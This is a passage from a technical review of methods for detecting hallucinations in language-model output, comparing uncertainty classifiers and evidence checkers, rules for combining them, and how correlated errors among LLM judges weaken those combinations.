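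Of the questions that led to hallucinations, between 39% (on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions) and 99% (on the financial summaries) had sampled answers that all meant the same thing. Standard semantic entropy is zero for these questions, just as it is when the model gives the same correct answer every time.

Some of this agreement may come from how the study grouped answers. The software converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers with similar enough embeddings. A wrong figure in a long summary hardly changes the embedding, so two summaries with different figures could be treated as having the same meaning. The results for GPT-5.4 support this explanation. A version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on amounts read from handwritten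 cheques, compared with about 0.5 on both for the standard version. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the graded version scored only 0.47 and 0.58. For sotorasib, where the true and false answers differ by one letter, whether semantic entropy detects the error could depend on the grouping method.

Token probabilities can help where the samples agree. The study's TopK score adds the average token entropy of the sampled answers to the variance of their average log-probabilities. When all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median correct answer. An uninformative score would put about 50% of them there, so TopK was useful on the dataset with 21% but not on the one with 56%.

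Pawar and colleagues combined semantic entropy with token features in two ways. The gated method uses semantic entropy when the samples fall into several groups, and otherwise uses a logistic regression on token features. The stacked method applies one logistic regression to both kinds of feature for every question. Both methods need labelled examples from the same kind of task. CoCoA, an existing method that needs no such labels, multiplies the model's uncertainty about an answer by the average difference in meaning between that answer and the samples.

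The table gives AUROCs for one version of each method with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| AmbigQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
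| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Long regulatory documents | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

No method led in all 26 combinations. A stacked method led or tied for the lead in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, a gated method in three, and a purely semantic one in one. The best stacked version came within 0.05 of the leader in 20 combinations. The datasets are small, with at most 200 questions and only 30 for the long documents, and on every dataset the leader's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

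The gated method's record may be weaker partly because it ranks scores from two different scales together. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, while the logistic regression returns a probability. If nine of ten answers share a meaning and one differs, the entropy is about 0.33 in the natural-log units the study uses, before any correction for unseen meanings. A question where all ten answers agree would rank as riskier than that if the regression gave it 0.4, even if 0.4 was a low score among questions with full agreement.

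Details of the datasets explain some of the other results. One AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction, so samples can disagree without any being wrong. On SQuAD, answer length was the strongest feature. The correct answers are short extracts from a passage, so a long answer is more likely to be wrong, but this pattern may not hold for other tasks.

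The scores also depend on factors other than whether an answer is true. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, cut the stacked method's average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA but raised it from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA. When the researchers generated GPT-4.1-mini's answers again, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31, which means it ranked correct summaries as riskier than hallucinated ones more often than not. The 95% confidence interval for the first run was 0.51 to 0.70, so an interval calculated from one run can greatly understate the uncertainty.

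These AUROCs are far below CHECK's 0.95. The comparison isn't exact, because CHECK uses medical text and compares several models, while the BNY study uses signals from one model at a time. But the BNY figures are probably a better guide to how well a classifier detects errors that nobody wrote on purpose.

### Rankings that change with the model

Access to a model's internals can improve detection, but not reliably. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. On Llama 3.2 3B, text-only, probability-based and internal-state detectors had nearly identical average AUROCs, between 0.659 and 0.665. Scores varied much more within the internal-state group, where a probe called MIND averaged 0.75 and another method that reads hidden states averaged 0.57.

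The best probes did well on some tasks. SAPLMA, which learns from labelled hidden states, scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on question answering and between 0.86 and 0.93 on using software tools. Li and colleagues trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on another part, which gave it an advantage over methods that need no training. No detector exceeded 0.70 on summarisation with any of the four models. Semantic entropy, with five samples per question, scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did better with all four models.

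Detectors can rank differently even on two similar models. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They asked each model 200 trivia questions. Semantic entropy ranked last with Llama, scoring 0.69, and first with Qwen, scoring 0.89. A simple measure of shared wording between answers ranked first with Llama and third with Qwen. The rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.80, which Mittal and Mittal describe as an inversion.

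That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Each AUROC is based on few correct answers, 12 for Llama and five for Qwen, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. With only four detectors, two random orderings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The result is a good reason to test a detector on the model it will monitor, but it doesn't establish that rankings generally reverse.

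Mittal and Mittal also traced one poor result to faulty labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. The automatic labeller had marked about 60% of the models' answers as correct, whereas published results for models of this size are below 30%. It counted the words that each answer shared with the listed options, and it apparently accepted many wrong answers. Faulty labels can also make a detector look better than it is, if the detector makes the same mistakes. This could happen in CHECK, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote and judged the trial answers and is also one of the five models that score them.

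## Fixed rules and the overlap of errors

The simplest arbitration rules use only each detector's verdict, flag or accept, and not the classifier's score. The two detectors can return four pairs of verdicts, and a rule assigns an action to each pair. To predict how well a rule will work, a developer needs to know how many true and false claims fall under each pair, which can't be calculated from each detector's accuracy alone.

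### Four rules on one set of claims

Suppose a system judges 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are false. The checker flags 85% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, and the classifier flags 80% and 10%. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that when one detector misses a false claim or flags a true one, the other is no more or less likely than usual to make the same mistake.

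If the two detectors err independently on false claims, both flag 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of those claims and both miss 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%.

| Verdicts | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 680 | 45 | 725 |
| Only the checker flags | 170 | 405 | 575 |
| Only the classifier flags | 120 | 855 | 975 |
| Neither flags | 30 | 7,695 | 7,725 |

An either-flag rule rejects every claim that at least one detector flags. It catches 970 of the 1,000 false claims but also rejects 1,305 true ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. A both-flag rule rejects only the 725 claims that both detectors flag. Nearly all of those are false, but the rule accepts 320 false claims, more than either detector would alone. Doctors combine tests in the same two ways. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the informal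 names for these rules as "believe the positive" and "believe the negative", respectively.

A serial rule runs one detector on every claim and the other only on the claims the first one flagged. It rejects a claim if both flag it, so it gives the same verdicts as the both-flag rule but needs less computing. If the checker goes first, the classifier scores 1,300 claims instead of 10,000, and if the classifier goes first, the checker looks up 1,700. In either order, the second detector never sees the claims that the first one accepted, so the rule can't be more sensitive than the first detector.

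The last option is to reject what both methods flag, accept what neither flags, and send the 1,550 items on which they disagree to human reviewers. Of those items, 290 are false. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewers judge all 1,550 correctly.

| Rule | Claims rejected | False among them | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker alone | 1,300 | 850 | 85% | 65% |
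| Classifier alone | 1,700 | 800 | 80% | 47% |
| Either flags | 2,275 | 970 | 97% | 43% |
| Both flag, or serial | 725 | 680 | 68% | 94% |
| Escalate disagreements | 1,015 | 970 | 97% | 96% |

Escalation matches the sensitivity of the either-flag rule and slightly exceeds the precision of the both-flag rule, but it requires 1,550 human verdicts. If the checker's and classifier's errors are independent, as these figures assume, the improvement seems well worth that effort.

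### CHECK's five cases

CHECK escalates disagreements and adds a case for coverage gaps. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues list five cases:

| Checker | Classifier | What the system does | Suggested meaning or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Confirms the answer as accurate | None given |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Marks the answer as a hallucination | Users may tune the model, for example by having it answer again with verified facts |
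| Hallucination | Fact | Alerts the user and escalates | Potential contamination of the training data |
| Fact | Hallucination | Alerts the user and escalates | Often a possible logic error in the model's reasoning |
| Coverage gap | Fact or hallucination | Uses the classifier's verdict and asks a person to confirm it | The person labels the text a fact, confusion, confabulation or contamination |

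The list has no case for a judgment error, in which the checker finds both the claim and its negation supported.

The two detectors disagreed on 42 (9%) of the 454 trial answers used to test the classifier. The checker alone flagged 28 of these, and the classifier alone flagged the other 14.

### When both detectors miss the same claim

Assuming independence is convenient because it requires only the accuracy figures that developers already publish. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives much the same reason for the assumption's popularity in medicine, where manufacturers typically don't report how their test's errors relate to those of other tests.

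The correction is a single number for the false claims and another for the true ones. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sensitivities, the share of false claims that both detectors miss is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *c*

where *c* is the covariance of the misses, the amount by which joint misses exceed what independence predicts. A positive *c* also adds to the share of false claims that both detectors flag, and it takes the same amount away from each kind of disagreement. The sensitivity of the either-flag rule is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) − *c*, and that of the both-flag rule is *s*₁*s*₂ + *c*. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, uses these formulas to combine a blood test with a test of droppings.

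If the two detectors' errors in the invented population now have a covariance of 0.06 among the false claims and 0.02 among the true ones, each detector's individual accuracy stays the same.

| Verdicts | False claims | True claims | Total | Total if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 740 | 225 | 965 | 725 |
| Only the checker flags | 110 | 225 | 335 | 575 |
| Only the classifier flags | 60 | 675 | 735 | 975 |
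| Neither flags | 90 | 7,875 | 7,965 | 7,725 |

Joint misses have tripled, from 30 to 90, while disagreements have fallen from 1,550 to 1,070. A hospital that judged the system by its review queue would see 480 fewer cases and might conclude that the system had improved. The queue would also shrink if the detectors had become more accurate, so the hospital can't tell the two situations apart by the queue's length.

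| Rule | Sensitivity, independent | Sensitivity, overlapping | Precision, independent | Precision, overlapping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either flags | 97% | 91% | 43% | 45% |
| Both flag, or serial | 68% | 74% | 94% | 77% |
| Escalate disagreements | 97% | 91% | 96% | 80% |

Overlap slightly improves the either-flag rule's precision and improves the both-flag rule's sensitivity somewhat more. Escalation does worse on both measures because it accepts or rejects a claim without human review whenever the checker and classifier agree. With overlap, it accepts 90 false claims and rejects 225 true ones, for a total of 315 errors compared with 75 under independence. Better reviewers wouldn't reduce these errors, since the claims never reach them.

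The overlap makes the classifier less sensitive to the false claims that the checker accepts, which are the ones the system needs it to catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people whom the first missed. In the table, the classifier flags 60 of the 150 false claims that the checker accepts, a sensitivity of 40%, compared with 80% over all false claims.

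With these sensitivities, the covariance must lie between −0.03, where there are no joint misses, and 0.12, where the classifier misses everything the checker misses. At 0.12 there would be 150 joint misses, and adding the classifier under an either-flag rule would bring only false alarms. A covariance of 0.06 is halfway between independence and the maximum. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the same halfway point to represent moderate dependence between medical tests.

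Fanshawe and colleagues show how wrong the independence assumption can be with real patients. They analysed 1,309 people who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer, and the first test detected nine of them. If the repeat had been equally sensitive and its errors independent, the either-flag rule would have reached a sensitivity of 99%. But the repeat missed the same patient as the first test, so the rule's sensitivity stayed at 90%. The rule's specificity (the share of healthy people it cleared) was 86%, better than the 81% that independence predicts, as the formulas imply. With only ten cancers, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 60% to 98%. The result is still easy to believe, because the test detects traces of blood and would miss a tumour twice if it wasn't bleeding either time.

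### Where the overlap comes from

Repeating the same stool test is an extreme case of overlapping errors. A checker and a classifier work differently, but their errors may still overlap. Software engineers once hoped that errors would be independent in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how that hope failed. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that developers can't assume independence, and in one experiment the 24 versions that failed at least once did so on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

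Two detectors' errors can overlap even when the detectors have nothing in common, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 false claims are hard. The checker misses 55% of the hard claims and the classifier misses 80%, while each misses 5% of the easy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group.

| False claims | Number | Checker misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
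|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard | 200 | 110 | 160 | 88 |
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 90 |

These are the 90 joint misses in the overlapping table. A claim might be hard for both detectors if it differs from the truth by a single letter, as "KRAS G12D" does. A judge that reads claims literally may miss the letter, and it changes only one of the many tokens the classifier processes.

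Shared parts can add to this overlap. CHECK uses Llama 3.3 70B at every stage, so a single misreading could affect the reference, the checker's verdict and the classifier's features. The classifier also learned from the checker's labels. If it reproduced them perfectly, it would get a perfect score on the 454 answers and leave no disagreements to review, so all the checker's mistakes on those answers would go undetected. Even detectors built from different models may share training data. If a falsehood is common on medical websites, one model can assign it a high probability and another can read an ambiguous passage as supporting it.

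The covariance can also be negative, and then the pair does better than it would if the errors were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* makes this point about program versions, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives a medical example. Antibodies to the COVID-19 virus can take weeks to develop. By then a PCR test, which detects the virus itself, is likely to be negative, so an antibody test tends to work when a PCR test doesn't, and vice versa.

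There is some reason to hope for the same from a checker and a classifier. Much like CHECK, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes using uncertainty signals to detect missing knowledge and comparison with evidence to detect confident errors. Su and colleagues found that a checker and a classifier succeed on different replies more often than two detectors of the same kind do.

But the argument about causes doesn't by itself imply a negative covariance. CHECK's theory predicts where the classifier will fail, and the overlap depends just as much on where the checker fails. Suppose that half of the false claims come from confusion and half from contamination, and that the classifier misses 5% of the confused claims and 35% of the contaminated ones. If the checker misses 15% of each, the covariance is zero, however poorly the classifier does on the contaminated claims. The covariance is negative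 only if the checker does better on the contaminated claims than on the confused ones. If it missed 5% of the contaminated claims and 25% of the confused ones, for instance, there would be 15 joint misses per 1,000 false claims instead of 30. If it did worse on the contaminated claims, perhaps because the same falsehood had got into the reference, the covariance would be positive.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues reached the same general conclusion about methods for finding bugs in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They found that the value of a combination depends on a subtle interaction between how good each method is and how their failures depend on each other. For hallucination detectors, this means the covariance has to be measured rather than inferred from the design.

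### How often language models make the same mistake

Several recent studies have measured shared errors between language models, and some tested the models as judges, which is the checker's task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

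Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes,

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is a covariance rescaled so that 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

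Using more capable models doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five older and smaller open models, each run with two prompts, had a correlation of only 0.21. The correlation was lowest, at 0.07, for pairs of one frontier model and one small model.

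In the invented population, the correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂(1 − *s*₂). That square root is 0.143, so a covariance of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of 0.42.

| Measured pairs | Error correlation | Joint misses among 1,000 false claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent detectors | 0 | 30 |
| Frontier model with small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 40 |
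| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 60 |
| Nine judges of entailment (Kohli) | 0.39 | 86 |
| Frontier models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 110 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the studies calculated correlations over all items instead of separately for false claims, and they compared judges with other judges. The errors of a checker and a classifier may overlap less, but there's no good reason to assume zero correlation if both rely on similar language models.

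Item difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap between judges' errors. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This kept only the correlation that human disagreement could account for, and the average dropped to 0.06. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the small models, and the correlation between frontier models on the same task barely changed. These adjustments may miss items that are hard only for frontier models, and neither study identifies the cause of the remaining overlap.

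CHECK's classifier compares models, which can reveal a confabulation only if the other models don't make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how 71 models answered four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Llama 3.1 70B, one of CHECK's five scoring models, and Llama 3.2 90B Vision gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

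In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar limit on voting among programs written by models. Voting among three versions achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

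Exam questions probably exaggerate how much overlapping errors would hurt a classifier. Many models can choose the same attractive wrong answer from four options, but a free-form answer can be wrong in many more ways. CHECK also compares full probability distributions, so two models that would choose the same wrong word can still differ measurably in the probability they assign it. But the finding that better models agree more often when they are wrong is a problem for any detector that relies on disagreement between models to identify errors.

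### A serial rule in practice

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. To choose which language model to install, Ren gave three models the same 2,989 questions with relevant guideline passages, using three prompts, and audited whether the answers stayed within the passages. Although the audit measures faithfulness rather than truth and both of its stages are checkers, it is a clear example of a serial rule.

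In the first stage, Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, passed or failed every answer. Ren reports that it flagged too many answers, with a precision of 0.36 to 0.57, because it also failed refusals and answers that were merely incomplete. In the second stage, GPT-5 sorted every failed answer into one of five groups: contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

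With the model and prompt Ren chose, GPT-5 confirmed 99 of the failures and attributed 33 to omissions and refusals, which gives a hallucination rate of 3.3% and a precision of 0.75 for Lynx on this run. Excluding a few unclear cases, the published counts imply a precision between 0.47 and 0.93 across all nine runs. This is noticeably better than the range Ren states. By either set of figures, the second stage removed many false alarms while rereading only a small fraction of the answers.

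The rule's weak point is the answers Lynx passed, because GPT-5 never reread them as part of the rule. Ren therefore had GPT-5 separately judge a sample of 50 of these answers from each run. Extrapolating from the sample raised the estimated hallucination rate for the chosen configuration from 3.3% to 23.1%. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B with the longest prompt, it raised the rate from 1.0%, the lowest of all, to 96.0%, the highest.

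Ren dismisses these estimates as a product of answer length. GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as unsupported if it didn't appear in the three passages, and longer answers contain more such detail. This plausibly explains the 96%. But GPT-5 also classified Lynx's flags as genuine or not, and if its standard for additions is too strict in one set of answers, it may be too strict in the other. Of the 99 confirmed hallucinations, 55 were unsupported additions. The other 44 were contradictions, which are less open to this objection and amount to 1.5% of the answers.

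Ren also argues that the audit shares no blind spot with the models it examined, since Lynx, GPT-5 and the answering models come from different families. Hossain and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because the three frontier models in their study came from different companies and still made many of the same mistakes. An answer that misled both Lynx and GPT-5 would count as faithful in the main audit and would also pass the check on the 50 sampled answers.

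## Rules that weigh the two scores or let one choose how to read the other

A fixed rule treats all flags alike, whether a claim's score barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. A rule that uses the scores themselves can distinguish these claims. It can also make the reading of one detector's score depend on the other's.

### What a score adds to a verdict

This example uses the same invented population of 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are false, with independent errors. The classifier's scores now fall into four bands, and the top two count as flags. The "very high" band holds 50% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, "high" holds 30% and 8%, "low" holds 14% and 30%, and "very low" holds 6% and 60%. The classifier's sensitivity is therefore still 80% and its false-alarm rate still 10%.

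| Classifier's score | False claims where the checker flags | Share false | False claims where the checker accepts | Share false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 425 of 434 | 98% | 75 of 246 | 30% |
| High | 255 of 291 | 88% | 45 of 729 | 6% |
| Low | 119 of 254 | 47% | 21 of 2,586 | 0.8% |
| Very low | 51 of 321 | 16% | 9 of 5,139 | 0.2% |

A rule that uses only verdicts can't distinguish among the 975 claims that only the classifier flags, 120 of which (12%) are false. With the scores, a reviewer could read just the 246 claims in the top band and find 75 of the false ones. The scores also split the 575 claims that only the checker flags into a group that is nearly half false and a group that is mostly true.

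### Adding, averaging and training

Suppose the checker misses the wrong letter in "sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" and accepts the claim, while the classifier's score is very high. There are several ways to combine these two results into one probability.

One is to add log-likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a result is the share of false claims that produce it divided by the share of true claims that do. The checker accepts 15% of false claims and 95% of true ones, a ratio of 0.158. A very high classifier score has a ratio of 50/2, or 25. The starting odds are 1,000 false claims to 9,000 true ones. In natural logarithms,

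log odds(false) = log(1/9) + log(0.158) + log(25) = −2.20 − 1.85 + 3.22 = −0.82

which corresponds to a probability of 30%, as in the table. The sum is correct only if the detectors' errors are conditionally independent. In the overlapping version of this population, 77% of the claims that both detectors flag are false, but adding the logarithms would still give 94%. The rule counts shared evidence twice and becomes overconfident when the detectors agree.

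A weighted average of the two probabilities is simpler. Some 2% of the claims that the checker accepts are false, compared with 74% of all claims with a very high classifier score. For a claim in both groups, an equal average gives 38%, and an average with four-fifths of the weight on the checker gives 16%. Averaging has the opposite fault to adding, because the result always lies between the two probabilities. When both detectors flag a claim, the separate probabilities are 65% and 47%, so the average is 56%, but 94% of such claims are false if the detectors' errors are independent and 77% if they overlap. An average can still rank claims well, but it needs calibrating before it can be read as a probability.

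A developer with labelled claims can instead train a meta-classifier, a model whose inputs are the detectors' outputs. A logistic regression gives each log-likelihood ratio its own weight, and adding the ratios is the special case where both weights are 1. Overlapping evidence generally leads to smaller weights. If training gave weights of 0.8 for the checker and 0.7 for the classifier, with the same starting odds, the claim about G12D would get a probability of 19%.

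| Rule | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---:|
| Added log-likelihood ratios | 30% |
| Equal average | 38% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on the checker | 16% |
| Logistic regression with weights 0.8 and 0.7 | 19% |

Averaging two scores can also work worse than using one of them alone. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that marks hallucinated characters in the output of models that read images by mixing the probabilities of a small trained detector with those of a large language model. On one validation measure, the small detector scored 0.457 alone and the large model 0.253. An equal mix scored only 0.330, because the large model assigned coarse probabilities to whole spans of text, which outweighed the small detector's finer-grained ones. With 80% of the weight on the small detector, the mix scored 0.462,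 barely better than the detector alone.

Developers can also leave the weighing to a language model. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on automated comments about code changes at the software company Atlassian, and defined a hallucination as a comment that the code change didn't support. Its most elaborate prompt told a model to argue that the comment fitted the code, then argue that it didn't, and decide based on the strongest evidence. With Gemini 3 as judge, this prompt had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a direct question. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75.

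Those gains are small for a test of 143 comments, 32 of which were hallucinated. Some published recall figures, such as 0.64, don't match any whole number of comments out of 32, so they are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments. A program that accepted every comment would be right 78% of the time.

### UniFact's two hybrids

The UniFact framework allows a direct test of averaging a checker with a classifier. Su and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each of their datasets and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They generated five extra answers per question for the classifiers that need repeated samples. The checkers searched 21 million Wikipedia passages and used the top three. Qwen2.5 32B labelled the replies, and judging by the human review, about 2% of its labels were wrong.

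Su and colleagues compared 13 classifiers and four checkers, and measured how often each possible pair made different mistakes. The table gives the averages. The "possible gain" is how much accuracy would improve over the better detector's if someone always knew which of the two to believe.

| Pair | Exactly one is right | Possible gain | When one is wrong, the other is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
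| Two classifiers | 31.5% | 11.8 points | 50% |
| Two checkers | 37.9% | 10.2 points | 50% |
| One of each | 42.8% | 14.4 points | 63% |

Su and colleagues conclude that checkers and classifiers are complementary. But interpreting the 63% requires considering how often each detector is right. If the averages in the last row described a single pair, one detector would be right on about 74% of replies and the other on about 60%, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.27 for two classifiers and 0.22 for two checkers. By this rough estimate, a checker and a classifier err almost independently, and their errors are much less correlated than those of the language-model judges in the previous section.

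However, these figures combine true and false replies. If one detector flags too readily and the other too rarely, most of their errors fall on different replies, even if they miss the same false ones. The low correlation is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't estimate how often both detectors miss the same false reply.

The first hybrid averages a checker's score and a classifier's score with equal weight. One version pairs the checker LLM-QA with the classifier LNPE. LLM-QA searches with both the question and the answer and uses Qwen2.5 32B as judge, while LNPE averages the model's uncertainty over the length of the text.

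The other hybrid, the pipeline, runs LLM-QA first. If the evidence supports or contradicts the reply, that verdict stands. If the evidence is insufficient, the pipeline uses LNPE. It resembles the gated method in the BNY study, but the switch depends on whether the evidence is sufficient rather than on whether samples agree. The design came from individual failures. In one, the checker flagged a correct answer after a search found nothing about the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in a Grinch film. In another, a classifier flagged a correct reply about which of two bands formed first. Su and colleagues attribute this error to the many ways the reply could be worded.

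The table gives AUROCs. The best classifier and the best checker are the winners for that row, picked after the test.

| Dataset and answering model | Best classifier | Best checker | LLM-QA and LNPE averaged | Pipeline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2Wiki bridge, Llama | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 2Wiki comparison, Llama | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA comparison, Llama | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
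| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| PopQA, Llama | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2Wiki bridge, Qwen | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2Wiki comparison, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA comparison, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
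| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

If one picks the best of Su and colleagues' five hybrids for each row, it beats every standalone method in 10 of the 12 rows, though they write that hybrids do so consistently. One of the five, the pipeline, does so in seven rows. The average of LLM-QA and LNPE beats both of its parts in only six, and it tends to fail where one part is close to chance. On PopQA with Llama, for example, LLM-QA scored 0.49 and LNPE 0.59, and their average scored 0.54.

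In that same row the pipeline reached 0.81, although it uses the same two detectors. One possible reason is that missing information counts as hallucination under LLM-QA's prompt, so the checker flags true replies whenever the search fails. The pipeline would pass those replies to LNPE. But the printed prompt specifies only a number between 0 and 1 as output, and the paper doesn't explain how the pipeline recognises insufficient evidence.

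The test resembles deployment in one important way, because the checkers had to find their own evidence. But the questions are trivia with short known answers, and the models could write no more than 30 tokens. After refusals were removed, 56% of the replies in the human-checked set were false, far more than a usable medical system would produce. The same model labelled the replies and served as the judge inside LLM-QA, so if it misreads a reply the same way both times, the error counts as a success. The study supports combining the two kinds of detector, but its AUROCs are weak evidence of how well they would work on long medical answers.

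### FRANQ: a different measure for each branch

The pipeline switches from one detector to the other all at once. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a gradual version called FRANQ. It is for systems that retrieve passages and give them to the model before it answers. Every claim is either faithful to those passages or not, so the law of total probability gives

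P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) · P(true | unfaithful)

This identity is exact and does not assume independence, but FRANQ's estimates of its terms are approximate. FRANQ estimates P(faithful) with AlignScore, a trained checker that returns a number between 0 and 1, and the other two terms with classifiers. The checker's score determines how much weight each of those two terms gets.

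FRANQ uses different measures for faithful and unfaithful claims because the claims have different origins. An unfaithful claim must come from what the model learned in training, so for long answers FRANQ removes the passages, runs the same tokens through the model again and multiplies their probabilities, a measure Fadeeva and colleagues call parametric knowledge. For faithful claims, it multiplies the token probabilities with the passages in place. For short answers, FRANQ compares several sampled answers instead, using semantic entropy for faithful answers and an estimate of how many distinct meanings the samples contain for unfaithful ones.

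These raw scores are not probabilities of truth. Consider the true claim that sotorasib with panitumumab is an approved treatment for colorectal cancer, when the system has retrieved only the 2021 label. Suppose AlignScore gives 0.10, the claim has 12 tokens, and the model assigns each a probability of 0.9 with the label in view and 0.8 without it. The products are 0.28 and 0.07, and the formula gives

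0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.09

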